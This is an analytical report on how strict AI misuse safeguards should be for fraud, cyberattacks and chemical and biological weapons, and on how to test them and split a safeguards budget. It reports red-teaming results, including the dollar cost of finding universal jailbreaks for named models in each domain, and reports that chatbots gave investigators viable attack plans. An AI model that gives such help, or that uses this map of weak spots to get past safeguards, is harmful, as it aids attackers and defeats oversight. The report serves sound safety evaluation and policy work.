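One objection to tolerating more failures for fraud is that its total harm could exceed that of rare disasters. Laws that count only single incidents leave out that total, though the victims' losses are just as real. The harm is also more than financial. Frontier Economics cites a survey in which 85% of victims of authorised payment scams reported long-term effects, which a refund doesn't necessarily remove. Of the 3,780 people the FBI warned about cryptocurrency scams, it referred 38 for suicide intervention.

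The formula can include this harm. Suppose that 85% of victims suffer distress valued at $5,000 each, and one victim in 10,000 dies by suicide, with each death valued at $10 million. These invented figures add $5,250 per victim to the $5,000 financial loss and tighten the limit from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 10.

Automation could make a much bigger difference. The table shows what happens if scammers make a hundred times as many attempts and the tolerance stays at $100 million a year.

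| Assumptions | Expected yearly harm with no safeguards | Highest tolerable bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $500 million | 1 in 5 |
| Lasting harm included | About $1 billion | About 1 in 10 |
| Lasting harm and 100 times the attempts | About $100 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, but each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed because of the model | About $10 billion | About 1 in 100 |

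In the third row, fraud does as much expected harm as GovAI's bioterrorism scenario and needs the same bypass rate as contagious agents. The objection is therefore correct in principle. Fraud gets a looser level because of its present numbers, and the total harm could become intolerable even if each loss is small.

A hundredfold rise in attempts probably wouldn't cause a hundredfold rise in losses. Scammers need bank accounts or other channels to receive the money, and a language model can't create those by writing more messages. Potential victims also have limited savings and may grow more suspicious as they see more scams. The fourth row is a more plausible result of extreme automation than the third, though no experiment has measured how quickly returns would fall.

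The growth would also take time. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, found that scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. At that rate, attempts would take about nine and a half years to increase a hundredfold. AI agents could speed this up, but banks would notice the increase long before attempts reached that level, and developers could tighten their safeguards in the meantime.

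Even a very strict safeguard on one model might not bring the harm within the tolerance. In the $10 billion case, if half of all blocked scammers switch to another model, cutting the bypass rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would reduce losses from about $5.5 billion to $5.05 billion. The $450 million saved may well justify the effort, but most of the remaining harm would come through the other model. Reducing that harm would require better safeguards across the industry or stronger defences at banks and online platforms.

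A limit of about 1 in 10 therefore seems reasonable for now, with a commitment to tighten it as attempts increase. If the number of attempts doubles and nothing else changes, the limit should fall to 1 in 20. Developers would need regular data from banks to apply this rule, because complaints that happen to mention AI would reveal the growth too late.

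## Testing whether a safeguard meets its level

A developer that has set a limit on the bypass rate has to test whether its safeguards meet it. Scammers make so many attempts that the developer can estimate the rate by counting how many get past the safeguards. Real attempts at biological weapons are far too rare for that, so testers instead measure how much money or expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

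### Choosing what to measure

For fraud and routine cybercrime, the useful measures are the share of attempts that the safeguards block and how long the developer takes to ban the person responsible. Suppose a scammer makes 500 requests a day, the safeguards block 80% of them, and the developer bans the account after ten days. The scammer gets 1,000 answers. Blocking 90% would cut that to 500, but banning the account after one day would cut it to 100. In this example, measuring only the blocking rate would miss the more valuable improvement.

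Bans are awkward to test together with filters, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore add a time penalty instead of banning testers. A separate team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks, which determines the length of the penalty. For fraud, the result also shows how soon a banned scammer could return.

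For catastrophic misuse, the effort needed to find a reliable way around a safeguard matters more than the share of prompts it blocks. The bypass rate depends on how many attackers are able and willing to make that effort. To meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, finding a universal jailbreak should take more effort than 999 out of 1,000 would-be attackers can or will make. Nobody knows enough about attackers to convert a level of effort into an exact rate, but a jailbreak that takes very little effort to find is good evidence that a safeguard is too weak.

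Each domain also needs its own result, because an average can hide a failure in the domain that matters most. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 500 expert-written prompts meant to get past safeguards. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and crime, including fraud and scams, but not cyberattacks. AI graders scored each answer using four to seven yes-or-no questions, and the average gave each model a risk score out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 and DeepSeek-R1 78.

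Only 30 of the 500 prompts concern biological weapons. A model that failed all 30 and passed the rest would get a risk score of 6, less than half of Claude's, despite having no working safeguard in the most dangerous domain. Knight and colleagues also break the scores down by subject, and a developer should use those figures when checking whether a safeguard meets a particular level.

Each harmful prompt in FORTRESS has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't look good by refusing everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.8 out of 100 for refusing harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 1.4, but its risk score was 66.

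### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published a much larger comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tried 1,500 jailbreaks on models from four companies. The researchers built the jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined the blocks at random for 1,000 of the jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

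The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They ran a second round with 24 requests, then tried the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests for the domain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

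| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,000 | 0 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, so the cost of random search greatly overstates what a skilled attacker would spend. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that it could also understate the cost for attackers without FAR.AI's software. Even $14,000 is not prohibitive, since Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice may have almost $30,000, but the $14,000 figure is only a lower bound.

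Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak in a particular domain and confirm that it works. This estimate gives less weight to near-duplicate jailbreaks.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | More than $14,200 each |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 each |
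| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | More than $14,200 each |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | More than $14,200 each |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | More than $14,200 each |

The order of the domains depends on how one calculates the cost of a jailbreak. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24, which makes cyber the model's weakest domain. In the table, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The order of the models is more reliable, because it stayed the same under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

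Biology is the exception for both of the weaker models. According to the announcement, $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the technical results contain no universal biological jailbreak for that model. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none of them worked well enough on Grok 4.5 to count as universal. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Judged by the total number of universal jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 was no safer than Grok 4.3, although it had improved in biology, the domain with the highest stakes.

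Biology-specific filters probably explain much of this pattern. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's service rejected at least 97% of the biological requests before the model began to answer, but under 3% of the chemical ones and none of the cyber ones. Grok's service rejected more than 80% of the biological requests and none of the cyber ones. But early rejection isn't essential, since GPT-5.6 Sol's service let nearly all the chemical requests through to the model and still had no universal jailbreak.

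The biology results are also less certain than they look, because the automated grader missed many successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues checked it against human judgements of 600 answers and found that it missed 33% of the successes in biology but only 11% in cyber. At that biology miss rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate can't have been that high for the ten jailbreaks that counted as universal against Grok 4.3, and the sample was small enough that the true average miss rate for biology could be 23%. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect comparisons between models, which seems right, but the errors could make biology look safer than cyber.

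Repeating a plain request was sometimes enough to get a harmful answer without a jailbreak. The researchers repeated each request ten times, and Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 most technical requests. Seven of the 15 concerned radiological or nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave harmful answers to one request, and Claude Fable 5 gave none.

FAR.AI did not test fraud. Timm and colleagues think safeguards that fail against biological weapons and cyberattacks are probably weak elsewhere too, because developers have put most of their effort into those two domains. That is plausible, but it doesn't give a bypass rate for scams. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published a framework in 2026 for measuring how much AI models can assist with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Its results would help estimate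 *s*, the uplift, but a developer would still have to measure *b* separately.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used the same jailbreaks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that any major developer could meet the standard with defences that its competitors have already described and deployed. They recommend separate filters for requests and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal activity.

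Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall short of the standard. A model that meets it could still be insecure, because the standard leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. It also has the same requirements for every domain, so it can't show whether a developer has reached 1 in 1,000 for contagious agents or only 1 in 10. The standard is most useful for ruling models out. For example, FAR.AI suggests that governments could make it a condition for buying AI systems.

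### How long experts need

The time experts need to break a safeguard is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Using a public jailbreak, testers needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer biological misuse requests reliably. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, but its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined.

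Progress outside biology was much slower. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer that published only the first figure would badly mislead readers about its safeguards against fraud or chemical weapons.

Cyber safeguards have since become harder to break. In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks carried out by AI agents. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the model's July release, according to the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation. Some took only hours to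 develop. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference between FAR.AI's result and the institute's, but the main reason is probably that FAR.AI used fixed prompts, while the institute's experts could learn from each refusal. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,000.

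Davies calls time a rough metric, and it depends heavily on who is testing and what they already know. If a jailbreak takes an expert six hours to develop, most ordinary criminals probably can't develop their own, so the safeguard may be consistent with the limit of 1 in 10 for routine cybercrime as long as nobody shares a jailbreak. Six hours would hardly slow down a state agency planning a systemic attack, and seven hours is similarly little for a trained team that wants a biological weapon. Meeting the limit of 1 in 1,000 would therefore depend on bans, monitoring and quick repairs as well as on the difficulty of the jailbreak.

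### How many trials are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the bypass rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the true rate is *b*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − b)^n ≈ e^(−bn)

This chance falls to 5% when *bn* is about 3. Someone who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the bypass rate is below about 3/*n*. The table gives the number of trials needed for each limit.

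| Highest tolerable bypass rate | Where it applies | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | The invented scam example | About 15 |
| 1 in 10 | Fraud, routine cybercrime and the looser chemical level | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | Systemic cyberattacks and the stricter chemical level | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Contagious biological agents | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | The invented pandemic example | About 30,000 |

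A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so testing for the strictest level would then take about 47,000 trials. For the looser levels, a developer can measure the failure rate directly. If 80 out of 1,000 test scams get through, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 10%, which just meets the limit for fraud.

The thousands of answers that an automated test can produce are not independent trials. In the first stage of FAR.AI's tests, each model faced 1,500 jailbreaks on each of 40 requests, or 60,000 prompts. A jailbreak that works on one request is likely to work on others, and the 1,500 jailbreaks share the same 67 building blocks. The trials also have to represent what attackers would do. In the formula, an attempt is a whole project, so results from 30,000 separate questions are weak evidence about 30,000 attempts to build a weapon.

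The bigger problem is that attackers adapt rather than choosing attacks at random. If a test of 1,000 random combinations finds no universal jailbreaks, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of all combinations are universal. But FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. An attacker needs only one of them and can use each refusal to improve the next attempt. For contagious agents, a developer therefore needs both many trials in which no attack succeeds and a long search by experts who can change their approach.

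### Common errors

Testing only known attacks is perhaps the most tempting error, because a fixed set of prompts is easy to run and compare across models. The error becomes clear when a model does very well on the standard tests and new testers then get past its safeguards within hours. A developer can make the same mistake by relying on its own automated search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, yet outside experts still found some. Relying on single prompts, as in part of Cisco's study, is a similar mistake. Developers should bring in new testers regularly, and the testers should keep some of their attacks secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.

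The opposite error is to count harmless answers as failures. A hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle if the tester has shown only that the model answered a request it was supposed to refuse. Experts can detect this error by reading the supposed failures and checking whether they contain anything an attacker could use. FAR.AI's grader reduced the error by requiring each answer to be compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed, although it still wrongly flagged about 8% of the unsuccessful chemical attempts. Clymer and colleagues would go further and score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards).

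Many tests also ignore repair time, so a developer may report how often its safeguards fail on the day of the test but not how long each failure lasts. A universal jailbreak that everyone shares would exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000 if it worked for nine hours in a year. One sign that a test has missed this problem is that a jailbreak, or a slight variation of it, still works long after someone has reported it. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. That is the right procedure, but someone outside the company also needs to check the fix. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, and the UK AI Security Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

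The last common error is to test a model as if it were the only one available, which overstates both the harm from a bypass and the benefit of a strong safeguard. For example, if Claude Fable 5 refuses to help someone with a chemical weapon, that person could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $100. It isn't clear how much the jailbreak would help them, because Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate. A developer could find out by putting the same requests to the other available models, using cheap jailbreaks where necessary, and having experts compare the answers.

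## Dividing effort between domains and kinds of defence

A developer that knows how far each of its safeguards falls short still has to decide what to improve first. It should spend the next dollar or hour of staff time where that prevents the most expected harm, minus the value of the legitimate use it blocks. Biological attacks may have the highest expected harm overall, but if the safeguard against them is already strong, the same effort may prevent more harm in another domain.

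The main limits for the four domains all come from a tolerance of $100 million a year. A developer that exactly met every limit would therefore have about $100 million of expected harm left at each level, and halving any of the bypass rates would save about $50 million. Its choice of which rate to reduce would depend only on what each improvement cost.

### A $10 million budget

Suppose a developer has not yet met all its limits. Its bypass rate is 1 in 200 for biological weapons, 1 in 10 for chemical weapons and routine cybercrime, 1 in 50 for systemic cyberattacks and 1 in 5 for fraud. As in the earlier examples, the harm without safeguards is $100 billion a year for biology, $1 billion for chemistry, $11 billion for the two kinds of cyberattack and $1 billion for fraud.

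The developer has $10 million to spend, and each option costs that much.

- A stricter classifier removes 40% of the remaining harm in one domain. It also blocks more harmless requests each year, at a cost of $10 each: 2 million in biology, 3 million in chemistry, and 10 million each in cyber and fraud.
- Faster repair removes 20% of the remaining harm, but only 10% in fraud, where many requests don't need a jailbreak.
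- A downstream defence removes 10%.

All these inputs are invented. The table shows the yearly benefit in millions of dollars, after subtracting the cost of blocked requests.

| Domain | Remaining harm | Stricter classifier | Faster repair | Downstream defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 500 | 180 | 100 | 50 |
| Chemical weapons | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Cyberattacks | 300 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
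| Fraud | 200 | −20 | 20 | 20 |

The best option within a single domain is a stricter biological classifier. But if the same repair team can work on all four domains, faster repair is worth $200 million in total and should come first. A stricter fraud classifier would do more harm than good, because it would block $100 million worth of ordinary correspondence to prevent $80 million of fraud.

Each purchase changes the value of the next. After the repair team cuts the remaining biological harm to $400 million, the stricter biological classifier is worth $140 million and is still the best use of the second $10 million. Tightening that classifier again would remove another $96 million of harm, but if it also blocked 8 million more harmless requests, the net benefit would be only $16 million. A downstream defence for biology or cyber, worth $24 million, would then be a better third purchase.

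The table undervalues downstream defences because it counts only harm that passes through this developer's model. DNA screening also stops attackers who used another model or none. GovAI's bioterrorism scenario starts from a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic without any help from AI. Using GovAI's values, that is about $18 billion of expected harm a year, so reducing it by 1% would be worth more than $170 million. A government should therefore rank downstream defences higher than a developer does if the developer counts only its own share of the harm.

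Real downstream defences don't always save so much relative to their cost. Even if the UK's refund rules for payment fraud caused the whole fall in losses, they saved only about £1.50 for each £1 they cost firms.

### When another model gives the same help

If half of blocked attackers get equally good help elsewhere, a stricter classifier prevents half as much harm but blocks just as many harmless requests. In the budget example, the biological classifier stops being worthwhile when 90% of blocked attackers switch, not counting the $10 million it costs to build. The threshold is 25% for the chemical classifier and about 17% for the cyber one. Switching also reduces the benefit of faster repair, but not of downstream defences, which work whichever model the attacker used.

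Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are an obvious choice for attackers because their safeguards are easier to remove, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced user could make it do with further training. An open model could therefore count as dangerous at a lower tested capability than a hosted one.

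For cyberattacks, the evidence from 2026 supports strict safeguards on the most advanced abilities and looser ones on the rest. According to Lawfare, the UK AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. A criminal who needs no more help than GLM-5.2 can give therefore loses little when a leading model refuses.

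The gap is wider for the hardest tasks. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, which scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never ran code of its choosing in 41 tasks involving a browser component, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measures ability rather than what the public can easily get. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the remaining gap real but narrowing. A strict safeguard against systemic attacks therefore probably gives defenders months of extra time, which is valuable if they use it to fix flaws.

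In biology, open models had nearly caught up with closed ones on some tests of knowledge by August 2025. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory problems, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A novice who wants that kind of advice can switch to an open model fairly easily. However, Reflection concluded from its 2026 trial that Kimi K3 gave novices no material help with planning, so the open models they could switch to may not help them much.

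Trained teams may have fewer alternatives to leading models. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that state actors of concern routinely evade its access controls. They would have less reason to do so if an open model were equally useful, although they may also do it for convenience. A strict biological safeguard on a leading model is therefore likely to matter most for advanced research, where only a few models may be good enough.

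Attackers who want help with chemical weapons can already jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply instead of using Claude Fable 5. Strengthening the major models with the weakest safeguards would therefore prevent more harm than making Claude Fable 5 stricter, unless those models' answers turn out to be much less accurate.

Switching tools is probably easiest in fraud. Similarly, in deepfake abuse, another high-volume harm, users either get past a system's safeguards or choose a program without any, according to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*. A developer should still ban scammers, but it shouldn't expect total fraud to fall by the amount it blocks.

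*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how restricting access to a model delays different groups. The time needed to find an adequate substitute is random, and under the paper's baseline assumptions it averages about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. After one year, about 39% of the attackers would still have no substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders, whom the restriction was meant to protect.

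This doesn't make open release the better policy. Opportunistic attackers may make little effort to find substitutes, so a restriction could hold them back for much longer. Nobody can recall a model after release, either. In Commey's simulations, each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, came out best under some assumptions. Attackers who switch to a downloaded model also escape the developer's monitoring, which makes them harder to identify before they act.

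### The case for putting mass-casualty threats first

Industry practice largely follows the view that the strongest safeguards should go to threats that could kill very many people. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways, rather than on fraud. OpenAI's high bar for severe harm and Redwood Research's plan for monitoring biology queries reflect similar priorities.

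The best argument for this view is that a developer can correct a weak fraud safeguard after it fails, but may not get the chance to correct a biological safeguard if its failure leads to a pandemic. Few legitimate users need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so strict safeguards there would block less legitimate use than strict safeguards on all business correspondence. In the budget example, the biological classifier prevents $10 of harm for every $1 of legitimate use it blocks, while the fraud classifier prevents 80 cents.

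Developers may be preparing for the wrong attacks if critics are right that the worst ones may never come. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many feared uses of AI are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

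Supporters can answer that an absence of past attacks is poor evidence about new abilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts write and refine detailed scenarios of catastrophe, then use them to estimate probabilities and losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks. Such estimates would still depend on judgement, but they would make it possible to compare rare attacks with everyday losses.

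### The case for harm that is already happening

Others would give more weight to harm that people already suffer. Americans reported $17.7 billion in fraud losses in 2025, whereas estimates of the expected harm from AI-enabled bioterrorism rely on forecasts that may be several times too high. A developer working on fraud can also find out within months whether its spending helped.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a theoretical reason not to dismiss smaller harms. It describes how smaller harms from AI could gradually accumulate until they pass a critical threshold and cause an existential catastrophe, which is usually expected to come from a single decisive event. Although the argument concerns humanity's survival and not how to divide a safeguards budget, it identifies an effect missing from the basic formula: harms can make each other worse. If constant routine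 attacks exhausted repair teams and made a systemic attack 20% more costly, they would add $40 million a year to the $200 million of systemic harm in the budget example.

Breaking Defense (2026) published a related argument that developers should treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The article warns that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could also lead to unpredictable, heavy-handed regulation. Terrorists' current use of AI supports the argument. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, interviewed in 2025 and 2026, said the group had begun using AI years earlier. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for attacks, including bombings and strikes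 on the power grid.

Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that attention is limited. Lawson thinks that warnings of technological doom in the late 1990s distracted the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism, and that talk of an AI catastrophe could do the same now.

The main weakness of this position is that a large harm doesn't necessarily call for a stricter model. Much of today's fraud would happen without AI, and many scammers can switch to another model. Someone could agree that fraud deserves far more money and still spend most of it on banks and online platforms. Conventional attacks are a stronger reason for a developer to change its own priorities, because a single success can kill dozens of people and the requests are easier to recognise than a scammer's request for what looks like a routine business email.

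### The case for resilience

A third group would invest first in society's ability to withstand misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, taking its capabilities and their spread as given, and resilience as the capacity to adapt. DNA screening and faster patching are both adaptation in this sense.

In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available soon after the leading developers reach them, and that society should use the interval, or "adaptation buffer", to prepare. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model can't determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the user wants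 it for marketing or phishing, whereas an email provider has more information.

The record of safeguards supports this argument. Skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 1 in 15 chance of success. For cyber, OpenAI accepts part of the argument. In its *Cybersecurity Action Plan*, it expects advanced cyber abilities to spread beyond a few developers. The company wants to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt, and thinks that limiting such models to a small group of partners is the wrong approach, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). It would also keep safeguards and oversight.

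*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that societal preparation must reinforce control of advanced models, not replace it. The threats from open models are still fairly limited, so societies have a short time to prepare deliberately, and weakening safeguards now would make it shorter. Resilience is also hard to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the capacities that help a society cope with a shock, then choosing indicators for them. Until such measures exist, a developer can't easily tell whether a society has become resilient enough to justify looser safeguards.

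### What the disagreement depends on

The first point of disagreement is how much weight to give a catastrophe that has never happened. The novice laboratory trial suggests that expected biological harm without safeguards is roughly $20 billion a year, not $100 billion. If so, the stricter biological classifier in the budget example is worth only $20 million, no more than the stricter cyber classifier. If the true figure is $500 billion, the biological classifier is worth $980 million and becomes the best purchase. The repair team is worth $120 million in the first case and $600 million in the second, so it ranks first or second either way, and a developer can start with it before settling the disagreement.

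The sides also disagree about how fast downstream defences can improve. Commey's model includes a period in which selected defenders have access before everyone else. The head start helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take an average of 1/*μ* years to do this, attackers take an average of 1/*λ* years to find a substitute, and the period lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

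μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With six months of early access and Commey's baseline for attackers (*λ* = 0.95), defenders succeed about 74% of the time if they need three months on average, and about 32% of the time if they need a year. Commey doesn't account for leaks from the selected group or fixes that don't work, so the real chances are probably lower.

The case for resilience is therefore stronger in domains where defences can improve quickly. A software company can sometimes issue a patch within days, and banks cut some kinds of fraud soon after the UK changed its refund rules. DNA screening will probably improve more slowly, because it depends on nearly every supplier taking part. Relying on downstream defences is reasonable for much fraud and routine cybercrime, but premature for contagious agents.

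Finally, the argument matters less if the domains don't compete for the same resources. Specialists are hard to move between domains. A virologist can't easily take over a fraud investigation, and Breaking Defense notes that work on conventional attacks would require hiring experts in terrorism. Engineers who train classifiers can work on any domain, so the domains do compete for them. Computing power may be less of a constraint, since Anthropic's first-stage probe already screens all traffic with little computation.

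User patience may be the scarcest resource, because users experience the blocks from all domains together. If safeguards in four domains each interrupted a different 1% of sessions, they would interrupt about 4% in total. A programmer who left because of clumsy fraud filters would also no longer be covered by the biological safeguards, and might switch to a model with neither. Frustrating users with a weak fraud classifier could therefore make it harder to keep a strict biological one.

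### Investments that serve several domains

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, reviews five practices: filtering training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, access control and testing before release. Monitoring and access control are the easiest to share between domains. The table adds repair and downstream defences, and separates what a developer can build once from what it must build for each domain.

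| Investment | Shared by all domains | Separate for each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Stored records and tools for comparing messages across an account | Signs of misuse and experts to review them |
| Account checks | Identity checks, bans and detection of returning users | Proof of a legitimate need, such as a laboratory post or a security contract |
| Rapid repair | Staff on call, fast retraining and a way to switch off a service | Test questions and experts who can confirm the fix |
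| Classifiers | The system that screens traffic | Rules, training examples and strictness |
| Filtering training data | Software for searching the data | Decisions about what to remove |
| Downstream defences | Little | DNA screening, controls on chemical sales, patching and payment holds |

Faster repair came first in the budget example because its benefits are shared across domains, though it would not have come first for biology alone. Sharing also creates a common weakness, because a method of faking an identity that defeats the account checks will defeat them in every domain. Biological access therefore still needs a separate check on the person's institution. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up nearly all the shared protections for downloaded copies, because it can't monitor their users, ban them or force them to install a repair.

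### Predictions that events could test

Evidence may eventually resolve some of these disagreements. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and colleagues at the Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack and describes two hypothetical scenarios. The predictions draw on safety research and three years of criminal misuse of AI, according to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* page.

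In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026), Casper said that a major attack, meaning one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, would probably be biological, chemical or cyber. Casper also said the attacker would probably have used either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

A bombing that killed 60 people and was planned with substantial help from a chatbot would count against the first expectation and strengthen the case for prioritising defences against conventional attacks. An attack that relied on one of the best-protected closed models would count against the second. If the second expectation is correct, improving safeguards on the least-protected models is likely to prevent more harm than tightening them further on the best-protected ones.

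The second expectation can be tested only if people agree in advance on what "poorly safeguarded" means. The GAO got attack plans from all four chatbots it tried, and three in five models failed a terrorism safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. So after an attack, critics could describe almost any model as poorly safeguarded. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard would provide a fixed test if someone applied it to each major model before an attack.

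Investigators would also have to show that the model made the attack more likely to succeed, which could be hard if the attacker ran the model privately and destroyed the records. And the expectations are about what an attack would look like if one happened, so years without an attack would neither confirm nor refute them.

Claims about fraud are much quicker to test. If a developer blocks far more scam requests after tightening its safeguards, but banks see no fall in that kind of scam over the following months, the scammers have probably switched to another model. The developer could then spend its next $10 million on account checks or a joint project with the banks instead.
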